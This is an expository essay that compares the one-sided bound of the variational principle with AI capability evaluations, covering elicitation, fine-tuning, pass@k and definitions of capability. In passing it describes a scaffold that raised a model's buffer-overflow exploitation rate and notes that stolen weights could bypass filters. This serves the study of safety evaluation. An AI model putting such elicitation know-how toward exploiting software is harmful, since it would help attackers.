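# Does the variational principle's one-sided bound fit AI capability evaluations?

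## What a one-sided bound is in physics and in AI testing

The variational principle is a theorem of quantum mechanics about the lowest energy a system can have, called its ground-state energy, or E0. Physicists cannot calculate E0 exactly for most systems, but they can guess a quantum state, called a trial wavefunction, and compute its average energy. The theorem guarantees that this average is never below E0, so every guess gives an upper bound on E0. The bound is far above E0 when the guess is poor and moves down towards E0 as the guess improves.

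AI capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. AI companies and outside testers run them, partly to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. These tests also seem to err in one direction, because a model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been asked badly. Researchers therefore often describe evaluation scores as lower bounds on capability, meaning that the true capability cannot be below the score. How well the physics comparison fits matters in practice, because anyone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would much rather have an upper bound.

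### A model that fails and then passes

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With no other instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials. Jo then added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a user's question) that cast the model as an expert adviser, but it still failed 20 times out of 20.

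Correct answers rose to 17 out of 20 with STAR, a template from job-interview coaching that had the model write out the situation, task, action and result. The template doesn't mention cars. Jo traced the change to the "task" line. In all 17 successes, the model wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it framed the task around the person. Giving the model facts instead of the template (the make of the car, the driveway it stood in) produced only 6 correct answers out of 20.

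This pilot study tested one question on one model, with 20 trials per prompt, so it would only weakly support a general claim about templates. It is still enough to show that failures under one prompt don't limit the success rate under others. The model failed all 20 trials with the plain prompt, which puts its success rate under that prompt below about 14% at 95% confidence, but its success rate under another prompt reached 85%.

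*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up two weeks later, found that a longer prompt could lower the score. Jo gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same short STAR prompt and got 100 correct answers out of 100. Jo then placed the same template inside the system prompt of a working interview-coaching product, more than 60 lines long. The model scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer before it reasons. In one run, the model recommended walking, then correctly explained why the user needed to take the car.

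A tester who had only the long prompt would have correctly calculated a score of 0% or 30%, but neither would lower the bound set by the 100% score. The best score found remains the bound, however many worse methods people try later. The same holds for trial wavefunctions, as a few lines of algebra show.

### The variational principle and its proof

Write Ĥ for the Hamiltonian, the mathematical operator that represents a system's total energy. Some states, the energy eigenstates, have a definite energy. Label them |0⟩, |1⟩, |2⟩ and so on, with energies E0 ≤ E1 ≤ E2 and so on, so that Ĥ|n⟩ = En|n⟩. The average energy of a trial wavefunction ψ is

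E[ψ] = ⟨ψ|Ĥ|ψ⟩ / ⟨ψ|ψ⟩

where the denominator corrects for the overall scale of ψ. The variational principle is the statement that E[ψ] ≥ E0 for every allowed ψ. "Allowed" here is a mild condition: the trial has to satisfy the system's boundary conditions and have a finite average energy.

The proof, which the University of Manchester's *Variational methods* gives in this form, starts by expanding the trial in the eigenstates:

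ψ = c0|0⟩ + c1|1⟩ + c2|2⟩ + …

Scale ψ so that the squared sizes |cn|² add up to 1. Each |cn|² is then the probability that a measurement of the energy would return En. Different eigenstates are orthogonal, so the cross terms vanish and the average energy becomes a weighted average of the levels, E[ψ] = Σ |cn|² En. Subtracting E0 from both sides gives

E[ψ] − E0 = Σ |cn|² (En − E0) ≥ 0

because no probability is negative and no level lies below the lowest one. Equality holds only if ψ has all its weight on states of energy E0. Put in words, an average cannot be smaller than the smallest thing in it.

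Two features of this proof matter for the comparison with AI. First, it doesn't assume that ψ is a good guess. Second, the coefficients cn and the levels En appear only in the proof, so the physicist can get the bound by evaluating E[ψ] for the chosen trial, without knowing them.

### A particle in a box

LibreTexts' *Variational Method* works through the standard classroom case, a particle of mass m that moves freely between two impenetrable walls at x = 0 and x = L. The exact ground state is a single arch of a sine curve, and its energy is E0 = π²ħ²/(2mL²), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In units of ħ²/(mL²), that is 4.935.

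Suppose a student did not know this. The wavefunction has to vanish at both walls, and it is reasonable to guess a single hump between them, so the student tries the parabola φ = x(L − x). Inside the box the Hamiltonian is −(ħ²/2m) d²/dx². The second derivative of the parabola is −2, so Ĥφ is just the constant ħ²/m. The two integrals, taken from 0 to L, are then

⟨φ|Ĥ|φ⟩ = (ħ²/m) ∫ x(L − x) dx = ħ²L³/(6m)

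⟨φ|φ⟩ = ∫ x²(L − x)² dx = L⁵/30

Their ratio is 5ħ²/(mL²). The trial energy is 5.000 against a true value of 4.935, too high by 1.3%.

The expansion from the proof shows why the parabola's average energy exceeds E0. About 99.86% of the parabola's weight lies on the true ground state. Nearly all of the remaining 0.14% lies on the third level, which has nine times the ground-state energy and so raises the average. No mixture of states can have an average below E0, because no state has a lower energy.

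An adjustable trial does better. Chakhalian (2020), in *Exploring the Variational Method*, a worksheet from Rutgers University, sets L to 1, uses the trial x(1 − x) + b·x²(1 − x)², and finds the values of b at which the energy stops changing. At b ≈ 1.13 the energy is 4.93487, against an exact 4.93480. The energy also stops changing at b ≈ −4.63, where it is 51.07, more than ten times the exact value. The theorem guarantees that both energies are upper bounds on E0, but how close they are to E0 depends on the choice of trial.

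Physicists have a rule that helps with tightness, and AI testers have no known equivalent. If a trial state equals the ground state plus a small amount ε of an excited state, the error in the energy grows only as ε². Another set of lecture notes, also called *Variational methods*, uses this to explain why rather bad guesses often give good energies. An admixture of 0.1 raises the energy by only about 1% of the gap between the two levels. Without such a rule, a tester who believes the elicitation was "roughly right" cannot infer that the score is too. The long prompt in the car wash follow-up contained the entire winning template, so by any ordinary measure it was close to a method that scored 100%, but with one profile it scored zero.

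### Capability evaluations and elicitation

A capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. The tasks might be answering exam questions, fixing software bugs, or breaking into a practice network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully displaying it). Testers observe only performance, so a model that fails a task may still have the competence.

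Elicitation is anything testers do to draw out a model's best performance. They can reword the prompt, allow the model more computation, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. The elicited score is the model's score under one particular method.

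The effect of the elicitation method varies a great deal between tasks, but it can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that on certain agentic tasks (ones where the model acts over many steps), changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag* argues that a capability claim with no description of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. That seems right. In the first car wash result, for example, it was true that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the question wrong with an empty system prompt, but false that it gets the question wrong in general.

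### The correspondence and the change of sign

For a given model, task and scoring method, let S(e) be the expected score under elicitation method e. Let C be the capability under stated conditions, meaning the highest expected score any allowed method can reach within a stated budget. The parts of the variational principle and of an AI evaluation then match as follows.

| Quantum mechanics | Capability evaluation |
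| --- | --- |
| The system, with its Hamiltonian Ĥ | The model, the task and the scoring rule |
| Trial wavefunction ψ | Elicitation method e |
| Average energy E[ψ] | Expected score S(e) |
| Ground-state energy E0, a minimum | Capability C, a maximum |
| E[ψ] ≥ E0, an upper bound on E0 | S(e) ≤ C, a lower bound on C |
| Excess energy E[ψ] − E0 | Elicitation gap C − S(e) |

The inequality changes direction because physicists look for the smallest possible energy, while testers look for the largest possible score. Any particular trial gives an energy at or above the minimum, and any particular testing method gives a score at or below the maximum. Putting a minus sign in front of the score and treating it as an "energy" makes finding the highest score the same problem as finding the lowest energy, so both bounds become the same inequality.

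The two inequalities hold for different reasons, though. E0 is defined independently of any trial state, as the lowest value that a measurement of the energy can return. The variational principle is that the average energy of any guessed state is at least E0, which needs a proof. Here C is the maximum of S(e), so S(e) ≤ C is true by definition, just as no pupil in a class is taller than the tallest one. The inequality adds nothing to the definition of the maximum, which has to specify the allowed methods and the budget before a score can bound anything.

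Another difference is that the 5.000 for the parabola is an exact integral, while the 85% for the STAR template is an estimate from 20 trials. The expected score is what bounds C, and testers see only a sample of it. At 95% confidence, 17 successes out of 20 support a success rate of at least about 66%, so a cautious tester would claim that instead of 85%.

### One success against all methods

With those differences noted, the same logic sits under both columns of the table. Take a threshold score t. The claim that a model can reach it is existential:

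there is an allowed method e with S(e) ≥ t

The claim that a model cannot reach it is universal:

for every allowed method e, S(e) < t

The existential and universal claims are negations of each other, but the universal claim is much harder to establish. One example proves the existential claim. The universal claim covers every allowed method, including those nobody has thought of, so no list of failures can prove it.

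A recent proof in mathematics illustrates that an existential claim about a model's capability needs only one success. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. The conjecture concerns networks in which no single link is the only connection between two parts, and it states that every such network has a collection of loops that together pass along each link exactly twice. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that the prompt included an instruction not to give up. One correct proof establishes that the model could do this, whether or not the encouragement helped. Howlett describes no failed run without the encouragement, so the article doesn't establish how much it contributed.

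Physics has the same division. The parabola proves that E0 is at most 5.000. Proving that E0 is at least, say, 4.9 would mean showing that every possible state of the particle has an energy of at least 4.9, and no number of trial energies above 4.9 would show that. Physicists can bound energies from below, but they need extra information about the system and a different theorem.

Failed attempts are still evidence that a model cannot do a task, though they don't prove it. If skilled people try fifty varied methods and all of them fail, we should be more confident that the model cannot do the task. How much more confident depends on how well they searched, which we can't tell from the failures alone. A tester who reports that a model "cannot" do something is therefore making a judgement about the quality of the search, and should make this clear in the report.

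Which side is easier to prove also depends on the claim. If the favourable claim is that a model is reliable, meaning that it always answers correctly, then that claim is universal and a single failure refutes it. The 20 trials with the STAR template included both successes and failures, so they proved that Sonnet 4.5 could answer the car wash question but did not do so reliably.

### Dijkstra's version and its exceptions

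Computer scientists met this problem earlier, when testing whether programs were reliable. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that tests can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". One input on which a program goes wrong proves that it has a bug, but saying that it has none is a claim about every input. Capability testing has the same logical form, except that testers search over elicitation methods instead of inputs and look for a success instead of a failure.

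People often quote Dijkstra's line about testing without the example that led up to it. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. The number of different multiplications was finite, 2⁵⁴, so in principle an engineer could check them all. Each took some tens of microseconds, so Dijkstra estimated that the full check would take more than 10,000 years. A companion lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, assumes 2¹⁴ multiplications a second and arrives at 30,000 years. The obstacle in this case was the number of multiplications, which is much smaller for shorter numbers. At the lecture's speed, an engineer could run all 2¹⁶ checks on an 8-bit circuit in four seconds, and testing could then show the absence of bugs.

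The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists such exceptions. A tester can try every input when there are few enough. Even when there are infinitely many, tests show whether the program works on the inputs tried, which may be the only ones anyone cares about. Testing can also complete a proof. If someone first proves that a program treats all inputs in a class alike, one test per class is enough.

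These exceptions apply unevenly to AI evaluations. If the allowed methods are five fixed prompts and the testers run all five often enough, they can bound the maximum score over those five from above as well as from below. They can then prove a universal statement such as "none of these five prompts gets more than 10%", up to sampling error, but that is rarely the statement anyone wants. Prompts in general, like Dijkstra's multiplications, are finite in number but too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 pieces, far more than the multiplications Dijkstra considered. Grouping prompts into classes would help if someone could prove that all prompts within a class get the same score, but this looks unpromising because small changes matter too much. Jo cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which subtle formatting changes alone moved accuracy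 by up to 76 percentage points.

Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. An engineer who knows how a multiplier is built can argue that if certain cases work, the others must too. The proof of the variational principle is somewhat similar, since it covers every trial state by using the structure they all share. Nobody yet has a comparable argument that uses the structure of a large neural network to establish everything it can do.

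### From sampling to lower bounds

The argument took its present form with language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Users controlled GPT-3 almost entirely through the text they typed, and that year some were already arguing that sampling from a model can prove that the model knows something but can't prove that it doesn't. For example, GPT-3's arithmetic improved a great deal when users put commas in long numbers. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a set of questions that the model got wrong, but they had reached it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a modified version. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. On this view, testers should ask whether any prompt works for a task, and one prompt's failure is mostly evidence about that prompt.

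If a failed test never counts because a better prompt might exist, no test can refute the claim that the model can do the task. And if any prompt is allowed, one that includes the answer will succeed. The set of allowed methods therefore needs limits, but the asymmetry between success and failure still holds within those limits.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base a policy argument on this asymmetry. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and they argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. Their main example is a cybersecurity test called CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common type of memory error in software. With a new scaffold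 built by Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and 100% with several attempts. The rise from 5% to 71% is the more informative comparison, because allowing several attempts increases the budget as well as changing the method.

Barnett and Thiergart go further than the logic of a one-sided bound when they write that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Their reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is anywhere near its best. In the particle-in-a-box example, a student can compare 5.000 with the exact 4.935 and see how much room is left for improvement. A tester who had recorded 5% on the buffer overflow test had no such figure for comparison and could not tell from the score that 71% was possible. People who put more trust in negative results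 have to show that their search was good enough for such scores to be near the best achievable.

Barnett and Thiergart also allow one exception. When the concern is misuse by people, evaluators need to find only what attackers could get the model to do. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. If they are better than any likely attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, their failure is some evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, and they point out that stolen or openly published model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would give attackers nearly the same advantages. They think the exception fails for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw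 out.

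## Defining the capability to be bounded

Asking whether a search came near the best achievable score assumes that there is one best score. In physics there is, because the Hamiltonian and the boundary conditions fix E0 before anybody guesses a wavefunction. In an AI evaluation, somebody has to choose the task, the scorer, what counts as the model, which methods testers may use and how much they may spend, and each choice changes the quantity that the score bounds. The main objection to the comparison with the variational principle is that this quantity depends partly on the evaluator's decisions, whereas E0 is a property of the physical system.

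For the particle in a box, the lowest energy in Chakhalian's family of adjustable trials was 4.93487, and the lowest over all allowed states, E0, is 4.93480. E0 does not depend on which family the physicist chose. A capability is more like the 4.93487, because it is the best value within a set of methods that somebody picked. The physicist can widen the family to include every allowed state, and the lowest energy is then E0. But if an evaluator allows every possible method, the best score rises to 100% on almost any task and no longer describes the model.

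Physicists have to exclude some trials too. Suppose the student forgot that the wavefunction must vanish at the walls and tried a constant. Its second derivative is zero, so the same integrals would give an energy of zero, well below the true minimum of 4.935. The bound holds only for allowed states, and a constant is not one because its sudden drop at the walls would require infinite energy, which an integral over the inside of the box misses. The student can work out from the walls which trials to exclude, but an evaluator has to write a rule for which prompts to exclude.

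### What counts as the model

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* breaks the evaluator's choices into parts, including the task, the evaluated subject, the prompts, the metric and an "operational context" that covers tools, settings and the inference budget. The evaluated subject is hard to specify. A language model's core is a function that takes a list of tokens (word-pieces) and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Producing text also requires a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a procedure for picking the next token from the scores. Commercial products add hidden instructions, tools and content filters.

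In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) count only the core function as the model and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed in every evaluation can count as part of the model.

Whether a system has a capability can depend on whether its content filter counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model with a harmful ability behind a perfect filter. The filtered product can't do the harmful thing, but the model still can. An evaluator who tests the product and reports the result as a bound on "the model" has bounded the wrong quantity for anyone worried about stolen weights, because a thief could run the model without the filter.

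### Why an unrestricted maximum is empty

The simplest way to get a perfect score is to put the answer in the prompt. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but this shows only that it can follow an instruction. The same method works for any question whose answer fits in a prompt, so the maximum score over all prompts is close to 100% even for a model that can't add. No tester would do this on purpose, but milder versions are harder to rule out, such as a hint or a scaffold that splits the task into steps so small that its designer did most of the thinking.

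Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Testers can train a model on the test questions until it repeats the answers, or on so many similar problems that it learns the skill. The maximum over all possible training runs therefore describes what the network could be trained to do, which for a large network is a great deal.

A model with no knowledge can answer a question correctly if it guesses enough times. A random guess at a four-option question is wrong 75% of the time, so the chance that 20 guesses are all wrong is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. The probability that at least one is right, written pass@20, is 99.7%. Longer answers take more attempts, but the result is the same. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in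 10⁴⁷ at each attempt. UNIFORM would eventually produce the answer, but it would be silly to credit it with the ability.

### Capability under stated conditions

The remedy is to write the limits into the definition. For a model M, a task T, a scoring rule r, a set of allowed methods A and a budget B, let

C = sup { expected score r of M on T under e : e in A, cost(e) ≤ B }

where "sup", short for supremum, is the smallest number that no allowed method's expected score exceeds. If some method attains it, the supremum is just the highest score. Each term removes a particular ambiguity.

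| Term | What the evaluator states | What this restores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M | The weights, and any surrounding software that counts as the model | One fixed system, as with a fixed Hamiltonian |
| T | The questions or jobs, and where they come from | One quantity to bound, instead of "coding" in general |
| r | What counts as success, and over how many attempts | A chance level to compare the score with |
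| A | Which prompts, scaffolds and training are admissible | The exclusion of methods that supply the answer or the skill |
| B | Limits on tokens, attempts, money and training data | The possibility of failing at all |

Once all five terms are in place, C has a definite value before anyone searches, even if nobody knows it. The objection still holds in that C depends on the terms. The ground-state energy of a particle in a box similarly depends on the width of the box, and quoting it without the width would be useless. But the width can be measured, whereas A and B are chosen by people who may prefer a particular answer. For example, a company that wanted a low C could get one by forbidding fine-tuning.

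Adding methods to A or raising B can never lower C, because everything that worked before is still available. A success under narrow conditions therefore gives a lower bound under all wider ones. An upper bound transfers only to narrower conditions. If testers somehow proved that no prompt gets a model above 10%, that limit would also hold for any smaller set of prompts, but it would not apply to someone who can fine-tune the model.

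Similar definitions already exist. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This is S(e) if the protocol specifies a single method, and C if it specifies a set of methods to search. In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) defines the best achievable loss as the lowest over all decision rules whose cost stays within a budget. This is the formula for C with the sign reversed, so the loss of any rule within the budget is an upper bound on the best achievable loss, just as a trial state's energy is an upper bound on the ground-state energy.

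Liu also shows why A and B need separate entries. Suppose a system must state whether two fair coins landed differently but sees only one of them. It will be right half the time however long it reasons. Letting it see the other coin removes this limit. More computation helps a system use the information and tools it already has, while new information or a new tool can change what it could ever do. Liu adds that an upgrade that replaces old methods instead of adding to them can make a system worse at the same budget, even when its eventual limit is higher. In the coin example, the upgraded system's budget might allow only a rule that gives the wrong answer every time. The example is contrived, but it means that replacing a model's old tools with a new one may not raise its measured score.

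### Drawing out a skill or teaching it

The rule on training is the hardest entry in A to write. Evaluators want to allow fine-tuning because it can reveal abilities that prompts miss, but they don't want to count a skill they have just taught. Harding and Sharadin adopt the convention that fine-tuning produces a new model, so strictly speaking, the new model's success is not the old model's. They add that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability.

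In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues trained only a small, randomly chosen set of each model's parameters. They measured how much this closed the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship, and the pattern held across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

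A hundred parameters stored as 16-bit numbers take up 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. It is hard to believe that much skill could fit in so little space, so most of what produced the improvement was presumably already in the other parameters. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, because tens of thousands of parameters take up tens of kilobytes, which is enough for a fair number of memorised answers or rules. "Up to 50%" is also the best case. As Donoway and colleagues say, the parameter counts are themselves one-sided, giving only upper bounds on the smallest number needed, because fewer might be enough if they were chosen better than at random.

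A follow-up counts information instead of parameters. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the fact that a model's predictions can serve as a code. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The experimenter works through the training examples in order, and records the cost of each label just before training on it. The excess description length is then

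EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the cost of label i at that moment and L is the finished model's average cost per label on new examples. It estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model absorbed from the training data.

EDL can distinguish between two models that reach the same accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, so a model that guesses at random needs 2 bits per label. One model needs 2 bits per label for the first 10 examples, which show it what the task is, and 0.1 bits per label after that. Its EDL is 10 × 1.9, or 19 bits. Another model improves steadily from 2 bits to 0.1 bits per label over all 1,000 examples, and its EDL is about 950 bits. Both finish with the same performance, but it makes sense to say that the first model already had the capability, while the second learned it from the examples.

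Donoway and colleagues report that when training elicits an existing skill, the information absorbed per example falls from the start. When training teaches a new skill, that amount can rise at first, because the model needs to see several parts of the skill before any of them is much use. After they taught a model multiplication in one form, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information thresholds they measured dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. With randomly shuffled labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn.

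EDL has limits as a measure of hidden ability. It depends on the training algorithm as well as the model and the data, so changing the learning rate can change the result. Learning the answer format can look like learning the skill unless the experimenter scores only the answers. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning. Still, EDL offers evaluators something more precise than the word "elicitation". A definition of capability could allow training with a named algorithm, provided it adds no more than a stated number of bits.

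Researchers had a similar argument earlier about probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to predict, say, whether a word is a noun. If a probe succeeds, the model may already represent the distinction, or the probe may have learned it from its own training examples, which is more likely when the probe is more powerful. Voita and Titov (2020) responded by measuring the description length of the labels, and Donoway and colleagues cite this approach as a forerunner of their own. The dispute suggests that accuracy after training will never be enough to show whether a model already had an ability, and that the evidence must include the effort needed to reach that accuracy.

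For dangerous capabilities, the resources needed to obtain a skill may be what matters. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to draw out a latent skill, while having to teach the model that skill is a higher and more predictable barrier. An evaluator could then ask how much data and computation an attacker would need, without deciding whether the model already had the skill.

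### The free-energy account

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line with the help of an equation from physics. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model (the model before further training) gives response y, and q(y) the probability after training. Many training methods amount to choosing q so as to minimise

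F(q) = Σ q(y)E(y) + β KL(q‖p₀)

The "energy" E(y) is low for responses that the trainer wants. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best q is

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(−E(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training in this picture multiplies each response's original probability by a factor. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1% and a common wrong answer has 50%. The right answer needs a relative factor of 500 to catch up. If the reward for it is one unit higher, this happens once β falls below about 0.16. The score may then jump, although the right answer was there all along. A response with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the factor.

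Language models give almost every string of text some probability, so a criterion of nonzero probability would rule out hardly anything. Li and Liu instead use accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce within finite budgets. Training is elicitation if it changes the odds of behaviours within this set, and creation if it changes the set itself.

They describe a range of cases between the two. Some behaviours already appear reliably, and training only makes them more consistent. Others are rare but turn up under repeated sampling, and amplifying them can produce large benchmark gains that people mistake for new abilities. Others require a chain of unlikely intermediate steps. Reaching them takes search, tools or feedback on partial progress, because rewarding finished answers can't reinforce behaviour the model never completes. At the far end, neither the examples nor the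 model's own attempts contain the behaviour, so someone has to supply new information.

Li and Liu stress that whether a behaviour counts as elicited or created depends on the base model, the sampling method, the scoring signal and the budget. A skill that a tester with 10 samples would call created may count as elicited for a tester with 10,000. So an evaluator can't use their account to draw the line until A and B are settled, but it does explain why people with different budgets disagree about where the line is.

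Rearranging the terms gives F(q) = −β ln Z + β KL(q‖q*), and a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative. Any trial distribution q therefore gives a value of F at or above the true minimum, −β ln Z, just as any trial wavefunction gives an energy at or above E0. The bound holds because E, p₀ and β are fixed beforehand, but it applies to the best value of a training objective, not the best score on a task. Li and Liu answer the complaint that their physics is just a metaphor by claiming only the mathematical form, and they don't assume that a model in training reaches thermal equilibrium.

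### Several attempts and the pass@k dispute

The scoring rule has to specify how many attempts count, which has also turned out to be contentious. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers usually estimate it from a larger batch. With c successes in n attempts at a question, the estimate is

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

which is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the batch include a success. One success in ten attempts gives an estimated pass@5 of 50%. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) uses this formula and treats pass@k as a proxy for a model's reasoning potential, on the grounds that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the correct answers that a model sometimes produces.

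Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. In the method they studied, a program checks each answer, and training makes correct answers more likely. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training helps models find solutions they could already produce but doesn't give them new ones.

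Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain this. Luck rarely gets a program through a set of unit tests, and the base models overtook their trained versions on programming tasks too. For maths, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one solution with sound reasoning. The researchers concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts (k), even random tokens would produce the correct reasoning, so they base their argument on values they consider practical, such as 128 and 1,024. They also found that distillation, in which a small model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of solvable problems.

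Later papers challenge the conclusion from several sides:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is right as well as its answer. Its authors found many cases in which a base model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, so plain pass@k would give it too much credit.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to overtraining on problems that the model can already solve. Some previously unsolvable problems did become solvable during training, but other problems dropped out, which hid the gain in the total.
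- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for models that use tools. In one of three task categories, the base model was slightly ahead at a single attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), the curves crossed near k = 4, and the reinforcement-trained model led by 4 points at k = 64.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accepts that the loss can be real and proposes a mechanism. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and the trainer samples eight, there is a 92% chance that all eight are wrong. Training may then settle on a wrong approach before the model ever samples a correct one. The paper predicts that losses should concentrate on problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

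The measurements by Yue and colleagues look sound for the models and methods they tested, but the general claim that reinforcement learning cannot add abilities now looks too strong. It also rests on a comparison of lower bounds. To keep the comparison fair, Yue and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same plain prompt, without worked examples, so each curve is a lower bound on what that model could do in k attempts with better prompting. The model with the higher lower bound isn't necessarily the more capable one. They did try raising the randomness of the trained model's output, and it still fell behind, which is some evidence that the gap isn't an artefact of one setting.

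Fine-tuning may raise a model's score when it gets one attempt but lower it when it gets a hundred, so testers should keep the untuned model's results too.

Which k to use depends on how failure affects the user. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt. Later it still solves those nine on some attempts, but none on all four. The share of tasks solved at least once, which the paper calls the ceiling, stays at 90%, while the share solved every time, the floor, drops from 90% to zero. The ceiling is the relevant figure for someone trying to break into a computer, who can retry easily and will know when an attempt works, while the floor is relevant for someone relying on the model for medical advice.

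### Success if the model tried

One could define "capability" so that it excludes the forbidden methods, instead of listing them. Harding and Sharadin begin with the view they think most practitioners hold, which is that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least some background conditions. A model would meet this definition if its prompts supplied the answer to every question. So they add the condition that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried.

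A model "tries" to add, in the sense used here, if addition is the best explanation of its output. This implies nothing about its intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether the output changes when the tester changes something relevant to the sum, and stays the same when the tester changes only the wording. A model instructed to output 57 fails, because its output stays the same when the tester replaces 23 with 24. The evaluator excludes attempts that fail the test and calculates the success rate from the rest.

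The definition handles the car wash question rather well. One could say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to get the car there when it succeeded with the STAR template, but not when it failed. But if testers may discard failures as non-attempts, a model could end up with a perfect record on the few attempts that remain, so testers need to decide what counts as trying before they see the results. Harding and Sharadin ask for a pre-registered test for this reason, and advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

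Safety training raises another difficulty. Suppose it worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try to produce hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin recognise the problem from older debates about people, such as the dancer who could dance but flails when trying to. They suggest one possible repair, which is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success, with availability measured by probability. This again raises the question of how small a probability still counts, which is a question about the budget.

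The definition also doesn't make failure conclusive. Under the procedure, a model lacks an ability if there are no background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. That is a claim about all background conditions, but testers can only run the procedure on several sets of them.

A different definition of capability would fit the physics comparison better. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that one could say a model can add if some circuit inside it performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. Such a capability would exist before any test, as E0 does. Researchers have shown that circuits exist for some specific skills, but to prove that a skill is absent, they would need a complete inventory of the model's circuits, which nobody has for a large model. The formula for C is less satisfying philosophically,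 but evaluators can use it now.

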